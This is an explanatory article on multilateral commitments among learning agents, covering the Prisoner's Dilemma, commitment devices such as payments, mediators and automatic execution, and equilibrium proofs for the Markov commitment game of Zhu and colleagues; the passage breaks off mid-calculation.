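# Multilateral commitments among learning agents: why they emerge and when they are stable

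## Why self-interested agents fail to keep mutually beneficial promises

A multilateral commitment is an agreement by several agents to carry out a joint plan, and it takes effect only if every required agent accepts. In a legal contract, for example, each party owes its part because the others have signed too. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence study such commitments among learning agents, which are computer programs that adjust their behaviour through experience to collect more reward. Each agent typically pursues its own reward rather than the group's, and such agents often do worse than they could. They may all prefer that everyone cooperate and still fail to cooperate, because none of them has a reason to do its part when the time comes.

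Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, separate two causes of such failures, following earlier research on why states go to war. In an information problem, the agents have missing or false information, and better communication may help. In a commitment problem, the agents may know everything relevant, including that cooperation would benefit them all, but still be unable to make promises that the others can rely on. Multilateral commitments address the commitment problem.

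### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows the payoffs that Zhu and colleagues use, with Agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

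| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Agent 1 gets 1 more by defecting in both cases, so it does not need to guess what Agent 2 will do. An action is dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other players choose, and defection is dominant for both agents.

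Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Yet both agents would prefer mutual cooperation, which pays each of them −1 instead of −2. Moving from one to the other is a Pareto improvement: a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. (The concept is a modest one. No Pareto improvement is available from the outcome in which one agent gets 0 and the other −3 either, since any change would hurt the agent that got 0.)

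If the agents can talk before they play and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs stay the same. An agent that believes its partner's promise still prefers defecting for 0 to cooperating for −1, and an agent that doubts it still prefers −2 to −3. The promise also reveals nothing about the speaker's intentions. An agent that plans to defect gains 2 if its partner cooperates rather than defects, so it has every reason to make the same promise as an honest agent. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk, which means they don't change the payoffs and bind no one.

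This argument assumes that agents can break promises without penalty. Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model two partners who each promise a level of effort on a joint project, and show that unenforceable promises may still improve the outcome when breaking them lowers the promiser's payoff. In the game above, an agent would keep its promise if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 1.

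Language models also mostly defect when they are given a description of the game and told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four one-off games of this general type. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is the one above with 3 added to every payoff, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Five of the models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth.

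### What independent training does

Most learning agents arrive at defection by trial and error, not by reasoning through a payoff table. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities for each situation. Its return is the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards often counting for less. Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

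When several agents learn in a shared environment over many steps, the usual model is a Markov game, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the sequential extension of a one-step game. At each step, the agents observe the current state and choose their actions, and each receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and those actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma played once is the smallest case, with one state and one step.

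A short calculation shows where policy gradients lead in it. Let x be the probability that Agent 1 cooperates and y the probability that Agent 2 does. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives Agent 1 an expected payoff of

2y − x − 2.

Agent 1 can change only x, and raising x lowers its payoff at a constant rate, whatever Agent 2 does. Its gradient therefore points towards defection from any starting point. Agent 2's cooperation raises Agent 1's payoff by twice as much as Agent 1's own cooperation lowers it, but Agent 1 cannot adjust y. The same is true for Agent 2, with x and y swapped. Both probabilities therefore fall to zero, although each agent would gain 1 if both rose to one.

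Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Zhu and colleagues trained two agents independently with proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient method, with each agent treating the other as part of its surroundings. The pair settled on mutual defection after a few of the 10,000 training iterations. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also reports mutual defection between simulated agents in the one-off game, except in one pairing, where one agent kept cooperating about 10% of the time for unexplained reasons.

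Playing the game repeatedly makes the outcome less certain, because an agent's next move can depend on its partner's last one, but defection remains common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by Foerster and colleagues in which independently trained agents kept defecting even in the repeated game. Agents that considered how their own behaviour would change their partner's learning instead discovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and defecting only after the partner defects. Independent learners do sometimes cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two players who use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value. They end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or none, depending on how fast they learn and how heavily they discount the future. Defection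 under independent training is thus a firm result for the one-off game but only a tendency in the repeated one.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a condition for when a selfish learner will move towards cooperation. In its model, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities: the chance that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and the chance that it cooperates after its partner has defected. The difference between them, r, measures how strongly the agent responds to its partner. Each extra act of cooperation loses an agent c and gains it b times its partner's r, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if the partner's r exceeds c/b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, c is 1 and b is 2, so the partner's r must exceed one half. In a single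 round with simultaneous moves, neither agent can respond to the other, so r is zero and the condition fails.

Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 agents, all learning by gradient steps against the whole population, with the same cost-benefit ratio of one half. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that almost always returns cooperation and, at this ratio, forgives about half of all defections. In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. In the mixed population, enough slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point to make cooperating worthwhile for the rest.

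### Unconditional and conditional commitments

Agent 1 gains from cooperating only if doing so causes Agent 2 to cooperate, so a promise to cooperate no matter what is of little use, even when it is perfectly credible. This suggests that a useful promise has to depend on what the other agent does.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies unconditional commitments of this kind, in which players first give up some of their actions and then play the game with those that remain. If Agent 1 gives up defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Agent 2 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so it defects and leaves Agent 1 with −3. The same move succeeds in an example from *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022). Two players would get 2 each by cooperating but are stuck at 1 each, because the first could get 3 by defecting while the second cooperates. The second player does best by copying the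 first, so once the first gives up defection, the second cooperates and both get 2. Unconditional commitment works in this example because only the first player needs restraining. Renou also finds that it can lead to efficient outcomes when players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times.

When agents interact only once and each is tempted to break a promise, the promise has to be conditional, in the form "I will if you will". *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) illustrates this with a divorcing couple whose settlement is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards everyone else, even a spouse who comes without a lawyer and cooperates unconditionally. With the payoffs used here, each spouse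 gets −1 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets −2, because the other side's lawyer then becomes aggressive too. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so cooperation becomes an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. The lawyers are a commitment device, meaning something that holds agents to their promises.

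Conditional promises need careful wording. If both players promise to match whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the promises, so the promises don't determine which will happen. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each player's commitment device respond to the other player's choice of device rather than to the resulting action. They use this approach to prove a commitment folk theorem, which extends it well beyond this one game.

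A multilateral commitment achieves the same result more simply. The agents propose a joint plan that binds either all of them or none. Neither mechanism rules out the bad outcome. Two spouses with tough lawyers are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, and the same can be true of two agents that reject every plan. Conditional commitment makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents, but whether they reach it depends on how they learn.

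### Four points at which an agent can defect

Defection, broadly, means taking a private gain at the others' expense. A commitment device removes some opportunities to defect and moves others to different points in the interaction. In the Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues, agents propose actions, vote on the joint proposal, and then act, and they can defect in a different way at each stage. Another opportunity arises over time, as the agents keep learning or are replaced. An agreement is stable when no agent gains by defecting from it, but the conditions for this differ between the stages and over time. Suppose the plan is for both agents to cooperate, and both would defect without an agreement.

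When proposing, an agent can offer less than its share. For example, it might propose to defect while its partner cooperates, and it would get 0 if the partner agreed. A partner that votes in its own interest refuses, and both agents get −2. An agreement is stable at the proposal stage if no agent can do better by offering less, given how the others vote. Only the other agents' votes deter an agent from offering less. The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained learned to refuse plans that would exploit them, but they also learned to accept plans that would exploit their partners.

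An agent can also offer its full share and then vote against the plan. Here that lowers its payoff from −1 to −2, but if its partner kept cooperating after the vote failed, the agent could defect and get 0. Voting is stable when each agent prefers the plan to what it expects to happen without it, so how the agents would behave without an agreement matters even if they always agree.

After everyone has accepted a plan, an agent can still break it when it is time to act, unless the environment carries out accepted proposals automatically, as in the set-up of Zhu and colleagues. Without automatic execution, the agent again gets 0 for breaking the plan and −1 for keeping it. The plan is then stable at the acting stage only if breaking it brings a penalty, or a loss of future benefits, that outweighs the gain of 1.

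Zhu and colleagues prove that proposing cooperation, accepting it, and defecting if there is no agreement form a Nash equilibrium of their game. The proof covers all three stages, but it considers one agent changing its strategy while the other keeps its own, whereas learning agents all change at once. In the populations that Wolfe and Plotkin study, cooperation can recover from a disturbance when learning rates vary, but they prove that it cannot when the rates are uniform. The people who run the agents may also replace them with more successful ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this for their one-off games by letting each language model's share of the population grow or shrink according to its score. The more cooperative models died out, and average payoffs fell from 7% to 2% on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation. An agreement is therefore stable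 over time only if small disturbances die away and agents that would exploit it fail to spread.

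## Choosing what holds agents to a commitment

Whether a conditional promise holds depends on the commitment device behind it. Research on learning agents has concentrated on four devices. The environment can carry out accepted plans automatically, agents can transfer reward to one another depending on what they do, a mediator can act for the agents that delegate to it, or agents can rely on meeting again. The choice depends mostly on what the system's designer controls. For example, a designer who runs the environment can take over the agents' actions, but one who can only move reward between agents cannot stop them from defecting.

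The table compares the devices using the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3.

| Device | What it requires | What it can sustain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | Control over all agents' actions | Any plan that gives each agent at least −2 | Agents must specify actions in advance |
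| Payments | A record of who did what, and reward that agents can transfer | Mutual cooperation, if a lone defector pays its partner more than 1 | The proposer may take the whole gain |
| Mediator | Control over the actions of agents that delegate | Mutual cooperation, if both delegate | The mediator needs a policy for every group of delegators |
| Repeated play | Lasting partners who see each other's actions | Mutual cooperation, if the chance of another round is at least 1/2 | Permanent defection remains an equilibrium |

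### Automatic execution

The most direct way to hold agents to a plan is to remove the opportunity to break it. In the Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues, the environment carries out the planned actions once every agent has accepted. An agent voting on mutual cooperation therefore chooses only between payoffs of −1 and −2.

The agents have to specify their actions in advance, which may be laborious. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent needs to know which agreements it would enter for every joint action in every state. If writing an agreement has a cost, the agent also bears it at each step.

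Automatic execution cannot compensate an agent whose part in the plan brings it nothing. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with Cleanup, a simulated world in which agents earn reward by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns no reward. The group does best if one agent cleans while the others eat, but the cleaner has no reason to accept such a plan. The cleaner might vote for a longer plan in which the agents take turns, if they can specify the whole rotation.

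### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove a commitment folk theorem that shows how much conditional commitment can achieve in principle. For every two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a single set of commitment devices with which the players can reach, in some Nash equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. Some joint plan must produce the payoffs, possibly by choosing between pairs of actions at random, and each player must get at least its minmax payoff, which is the most it can secure when the other player tries to minimize that player's payoff. The devices are voluntary, since either player can still play the game without committing.

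In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff is −2, because an agent facing a defector can do no better. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies, as do much less equal plans. In one such plan, both agents cooperate with probability one half, and otherwise Agent 1 defects while Agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 then averages −0.5 and Agent 2 averages −2.

The proof constructs the devices. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a pair of actions from the plan. If the plans differ, or if either player declines to commit, both play their fallback actions. A player that picks its number uniformly at random prevents the other from rigging the draw. Each player also chooses a fallback that holds the other to its minmax payoff. Submitting a different plan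 therefore gives a player at most its minmax payoff, and the original plan already gave it at least that much.

This construction is close to a multilateral commitment because it has a joint plan, requires everyone to agree, and includes a fallback. But the theorem only shows which agreements are possible. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and Kalai and colleagues expect that players would have to talk beforehand to settle on the same plan.

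Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, gets a sharper prediction by adding up to K rounds of negotiation. In each round, the players announce their commitments in turn and then vote in turn, and the commitments bind only if everyone accepts. The prediction uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. A player can always veto the first round and get what K − 1 rounds would bring, so extra rounds never lower anyone's payoff. Xiong shows that they strictly raise payoffs as long as a Pareto improvement remains. Since payoffs cannot rise forever, enough rounds lead to an outcome with no Pareto improvement left. The result requires that a player is indifferent between two outcomes only if everyone else is too.

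The folk theorem and Xiong's result both assume players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to players with private information, using devices that reveal the information only under chosen conditions.

### The regress in conditional promises

As the previous section showed, two conditional promises can contradict each other. A related problem is that players who move at the same time cannot react to each other's moves.

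As Kalai and colleagues recount, Howard tried to solve this in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy. Players choose actions at the lowest level, and at each higher level they choose rules for responding to the other player's choice one level down. The model avoids contradiction but is so complex that few people have applied it. Kalai and colleagues need no hierarchy, because their commitment devices respond to each other rather than to actions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. A newspaper could prevent this by printing only advertisements that give a definite price against every other advertisement it allows.

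Two programs that read each other's code fall into the regress if each decides what to do by running the other, and neither ever finishes. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) describes one solution, FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that the required proof exists.

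However, no method can verify the behaviour of arbitrary programs. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models read the partner's code and rewrite their own in response. They report success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. These are easier tests than a dilemma, because the agents mainly need to match their actions and have little to gain by defecting.

### Payments between agents

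Payments leave agents free to act as they like but change what their actions are worth. Suppose that an agent that defects against a cooperator has to pay it an amount p. The payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3 + p, −p |
| Agent 1 defects | −p, −3 + p | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and −p by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −3 + p by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if p is more than 1, and it is then dominant. Christoffersen and colleagues use a payment of 1.5, which leaves a lone defector and its partner with −1.5 each. When both agents cooperate, no reward changes hands. (A later section deals with how large such penalties need to be when enforcement is imperfect.)

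Someone has to observe who defected and be able to take reward from that agent, but nobody needs to control its actions. Payments also solve the problem in Cleanup, because the agents that eat apples can pay another agent for each piece of waste it removes.

Willis and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement in which agents agree, before playing, to exchange fixed shares of their future rewards. The largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant measures how severe the dilemma is. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps a share s of its reward, including any losses, and passes the rest to its partner. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields −1 and defecting yields −3(1 − s), so s can be at most two thirds. The comparison against a defector gives the same limit. This arrangement requires a record of rewards but not of actions. In some games with many participants,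 though, the agents would have to share almost everything they earn.

### The formal contracting theorem

Two agents offered the contract with a payment of 1.5 should both accept it, since it raises each agent's payoff from −2 to −1. Christoffersen and colleagues generalise this reasoning to Markov games. In their model, a contract specifies transfers between the agents for every state and combination of actions, as well as a transfer on signing, and the transfers always sum to zero. A designated agent proposes a contract before play begins. If every agent accepts, the contract adjusts their rewards for the rest of the game. Otherwise, they play the original game.

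With a rich enough set of contracts, all subgame-perfect equilibria provably maximise social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards. The set is rich enough if it contains every contract whose transfers are no larger than the most an agent could earn in the entire game.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will not accept less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total payoff minus the others' no-contract payoffs. It can get this much by proposing a contract that fines any departure from the best joint policy and uses signing payments to leave the others with exactly their no-contract payoffs. A less efficient contract would leave less for the proposer. If the others refused because they were indifferent, the proposer could get them to accept by offering slightly more.

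In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total payoff is −2, and Agent 2 gets −2 without a contract, so Agent 1 can get 0 as proposer. It proposes that both agents cooperate and that Agent 2 pay it 1 on signing, which leaves Agent 2 with −2, the same as under mutual defection. The outcome is efficient, but Agent 1 takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness could limit the transfers, though this might reduce welfare. Without payments, Agent 1 could get no more than −0.5 from a plan that Agent 2 would accept. It could then get more than Agent 2 only by sometimes defecting while Agent 2 cooperates, which lowers Agent 2's payoff by more than it raises Agent 1's.

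Real systems may not meet the theorem's assumptions:

- All agents observe the full state and know the game.
- The contract can depend on everyone's actions. A much smaller set of contracts is enough if the next state always reveals who deviated.
- Transfers happen without fail.
- Only one agent proposes. If several can, an agent may use its own contract to steer the game towards states where it has a better fallback when another agent proposes, and the result can be inefficient.
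- Agents accept any contract that makes them better off. When votes are simultaneous, an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Universal refusal can then be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, unless agents vote as if their own vote were decisive.

### Learning to use contracts

The theorem does not establish whether learning agents will find a good contract. When Christoffersen and colleagues first applied standard deep reinforcement learning to the game with contracts, the agents reached the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents. A likely reason is that agents cannot judge a contract until they have learned how to act under it, and by then the proposer may have settled on a poor one.

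In response, they developed Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), a training method that separates these tasks. In the first phase, the method draws contracts at random and the agents learn to act under each one, which gives them estimates of what the contracts are worth. In the second phase, it freezes that behaviour and trains the agents to propose contracts and vote on them.

With MOCA, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MOCA also generally matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise total reward in Cleanup, in a traffic simulation, and in Harvest, where agents are tempted to eat apples faster than they regrow. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who rarely interfered with each other and did best when trained separately. MOCA also did worse than ordinary training with contracts in a simple public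 goods game, where agents decide how much to invest for the benefit of all.

The form of each contract was written by hand, and the agents chose only a single number, such as the fee per piece of waste. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn how much to pay, but they do not test whether agents can work out which behavior the payment should depend on.

### Why payments need everyone's acceptance

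Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, journal version 2005) shows why it matters to ask agents whether they accept payments that others offer them. In its model, players simultaneously promise binding payments that depend on how everyone acts, and nobody votes on the promises.

In the main example, two players can each contribute to a public good. Both get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. Suppose each player promises the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than not contributing, and both players end up with 2.

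However, while Player 2's promise stands, Player 1 can do better by withdrawing its own promise and instead offering Player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution either player makes. Player 1 then does not contribute, because it would have to pay Player 2 for its own contribution too. Player 2 still contributes, but its payoff is barely above 0. Player 1 gets almost 3 instead of 2, while the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

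Jackson and Wilkie derive a test from this. A player's solo payoff is what it could get if it alone could make promises. In a two-player game, promises can sustain an outcome only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. Here the solo payoffs are 3 each, and no outcome gives both players that much. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 and −2 only just passes. If only one agent could make promises, it would defect and pay its partner slightly more than 1 to cooperate. That would leave it with just under −1, no better than mutual cooperation. Small differences in the payoffs can therefore determine whether unilateral promises work.

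Such promises can also destroy a good outcome that players might otherwise have reached. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of two drivers heading towards each other. The total payoff is highest when Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 2 respectively. Driver 1 can promise Driver 2 a payment of 20 if that happens. Swerving would then be so bad for Driver 1 that it will certainly go straight, so Driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 and Driver 2 gets 0.

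These failures all occur because an agent that makes a unilateral promise can only give reward away. It profits only by changing how the others behave, and the behaviour that suits it best may be bad for the group. If the others have to accept a proposal before it takes effect, the proposer can also ask for something in return. A proposer that can claim the whole gain wants the gain to be as large as possible. Requiring acceptance also ties the parts of an agreement together, so no agent can change its side while the others remain committed. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that efficiency will require bilateral or multilateral contracts, with some commitment that rules out further unilateral ones.

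Unilateral promises work better with three or more players, because a player can then bind itself by promising large sums to several others. None of them can afford to undo this commitment alone, though a coalition of all the other players still could.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader that commits to its own actions and payments without anyone's consent. The leader's best commitment is easy to compute when there is one follower. With two or more, the problem is often NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

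Geffner and colleagues return to acceptance, first considering a vote in which a single objection voids all promised payments. This lets players reach any division of the highest total that leaves each of them better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But they doubt that players could usually cancel each other's binding promises, so they propose small steps instead. In each round, players can add promises up to a fixed cap, and another round follows only if everyone agrees.

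In one of their examples, two players get 0 each in the original equilibrium, while a joint project would pay them 10 and −3. Player 1 promises Player 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, which brings the payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this schedule, the other ends the rounds and both return to the original equilibrium. The cap keeps each promise too small to upset that equilibrium, though a lower cap means more rounds. The method works whenever the original equilibrium remains an equilibrium after small changes in the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that players will find the efficient outcome.

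### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it, while the rest act for themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows one agent's payoff for each of its choices.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | −1 | 0 | −2 |
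| Agent cooperates | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than defecting if the partner delegates too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) builds on Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem that in any symmetric game, some mediator can maximise social welfare while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to it. The theorem concerns mediators with fixed strategies, whereas Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents by reinforcement learning.

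In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding the mediator for the total payoff of the agents that had delegated was enough to produce cooperation. The agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated about 98% of the time when both had delegated and about 1% when only one had. Without a mediator, the agents almost always defected.

The same mediator failed in larger groups because agents could benefit from staying out. In a public goods game with three agents, each agent can contribute one unit, which returns two thirds of a unit to every agent. If two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they gain 1/3 each, while the third keeps its unit and gains 4/3. It would gain only 1 by joining them. The mediator can fix this by contributing with probability 0.75 when only two agents have delegated, which lowers the outsider's expected gain to 1, no more than it would gain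 by joining.

Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training to find such policies. An agent that delegates must do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would by delegating. Each constraint becomes a term in the mediator's objective, with a weight that rises while the agents violate the constraint. With three agents, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for a pair, close to the theoretical 75%. Rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.89 with three agents and from almost 0 to 0.83 with ten.

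Besides the agents' consent, a mediator of this kind needs the ability to act for them and a policy for every possible group of delegators. Ten agents can form over a thousand such groups. During training, the mediator also needs access to all agents' observations and rewards. Delegating for longer means agents give up control for longer, but it gives the mediator more room to raise their total reward, because each agent then needs to benefit only on average over the period, not at every step.

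Two years later, Zhu and colleagues introduced a method in which the agents propose joint plans themselves, so they need no mediator with its own objective. Tewolde and colleagues have since compared several commitment devices with language models, as a later section describes.

### Repeated play

Agents that expect to meet again can sometimes keep their promises without outside enforcement. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each round is followed by another with probability q. Both cooperate until one defects, and from then on both defect. An agent that defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is q/(1 − q), so defecting brings no expected net gain when q is at least 1/2. If agents also discount future rewards, q multiplied by the discount factor must be at least 1/2 for this to hold. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold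 in this game.

The agents must keep the same partners, see what those partners do, and not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in the last round because it can't affect later play. The round before it then can't affect later play either, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Willis and colleagues add that a partner's shirking can be hard to detect, and that agents will shirk if they can avoid punishment.

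Repetition also leaves bad equilibria in place: two agents that always defect are in equilibrium however likely another round is. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that in an infinitely repeated game, almost any behaviour over a finite number of rounds is consistent with equilibrium. A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about what agents will do next.

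The threshold also does not predict whether agents will learn to cooperate, and independent learners often fail to, as the previous section described.

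## Designing how agents propose and accept a joint plan

A commitment device can only enforce a plan that the agents have agreed on, so a designer also has to decide how they reach agreement. Each agent might propose its own action or a plan for everyone. A plan might need the consent of the whole group or of only two agents, and it might bind them for one step or permanently. The Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues is one combination of these choices, and other protocols differ in ways that affect which agreements are possible.

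### The Markov commitment game

The game adds a proposal and a vote to each step of an ordinary Markov game:

1. All agents observe the current state, and each announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees the joint proposal, which is the full list of announced actions, and votes to accept or reject it.
3. If every agent accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If even one agent rejects, each agent chooses its own action freely.

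The agents then receive their rewards, the environment moves to its next state, and the process starts again. Formally, the game is the tuple

(N, S, T, (Mⁱ, Cⁱ, Aⁱ, Rⁱ) for every agent i in N, γ).

N is the set of agents and S is the set of states. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agents' actions. Agent i has a set of actions Aⁱ and a reward function Rⁱ. Its set of proposals Mⁱ is the same as Aⁱ, and its set of votes Cⁱ contains 1 (accept) and 0 (reject). The discount factor γ determines how much weight future rewards get. T and Rⁱ do not depend directly on proposals or votes, which affect states and rewards only by changing the agents' actions.

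Each agent makes its three decisions with three separate policies:

- The proposal policy φⁱ gives the probability of each proposal in the current state.
- The acceptance policy ψⁱ gives the probability of accepting, given the state and the joint proposal.
- The fallback policy πⁱ gives the probability of each action in the current state when there is no agreement.

The fallback policy depends only on the state, so an agent cannot react to a partner's proposal or vote when it acts in the same step. Agents also reveal little, since they announce one action for one state. By contrast, the conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues require agents to disclose how they would respond to one another's commitments.

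A short calculation shows when an agent should accept. Let P be the probability that all the other agents accept a joint proposal, and q the probability that agent i does. Write V(plan) for agent i's expected return if the plan goes ahead, and V(fallback) for its expected return if it doesn't. Agent i can then expect

qP × V(plan) + (1 − qP) × V(fallback).

Suppose an agent accepts a plan with probability q, and P is the probability that all the other agents accept it. Raising q changes the agent's expected value at the rate P × [V(plan) − V(fallback)]. If P is above zero, the agent therefore does best to accept any plan that is worth more to it than the fallback. If P is zero, its vote makes no difference, which is why universal refusal can persist.

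### Why mutual cooperation is an equilibrium

Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma by specifying a strategy and checking every possible deviation from it. Both agents propose to cooperate, and both defect if there is no agreement. Each agent accepts any plan in which its partner cooperates and rejects any plan in which only it cooperates. It can accept or reject a plan in which both defect. Under this strategy, the agents agree to cooperate and get −1 each.

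Now suppose that Agent 1 changes its strategy while Agent 2 keeps to the original.

| Agent 1's change | Result | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both cooperate under the plan | −1 |
| Proposes to defect | Agent 2 rejects, and both defect | −2 |
| Proposes to defect, and cooperates without an agreement | Agent 2 rejects and defects | −3 |
| Rejects mutual cooperation | Both defect | −2 |
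| Rejects mutual cooperation, and cooperates without an agreement | Agent 2 defects | −3 |
| Changes only its fallback, or its votes on other plans | Both cooperate under the plan | −1 |

No change gives Agent 1 more than −1. The proof needs to cover only deterministic strategies, because an agent that randomises gets an average of the payoffs in the table. The same holds for Agent 2 by symmetry.

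The strategies don't rely on empty threats either. After a failed vote, defecting is each agent's best action. An agent does better by rejecting an exploitative plan, because it gets −2 instead of −3. The strategies are therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a stronger result than Zhu and colleagues state.

Agents have a reason to accept a joint plan only if the outcome without an agreement is bad enough. Suppose Agent 2 cooperates with probability z when there is no agreement. Agent 1 would then get −2 + 2z on average by rejecting the plan and defecting. If z is more than one half, this exceeds the −1 it would get by accepting.

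### Why mutual defection is an equilibrium too

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium for two reasons. The simpler reason is that when both agents reject every plan and defect, neither can change the outcome by voting differently.

Defection can also persist when both agents vote sensibly. Suppose they use the votes and fallback from the proof, but both propose to defect. If Agent 1 alone switches to proposing cooperation, the joint proposal is for Agent 1 to cooperate while Agent 2 defects. Agent 1 rejects this, so both still get −2. The table shows both agents' payoffs for each pair of proposals.

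| | Agent 2 proposes to cooperate | Agent 2 proposes to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 proposes to cooperate | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Agent 1 proposes to defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Proposing to cooperate is never worse than proposing to defect, because the agent can still veto a plan that would exploit it. If Agent 1 proposes cooperation with probability x and Agent 2 with probability y, each agent's expected payoff is

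xy − 2.

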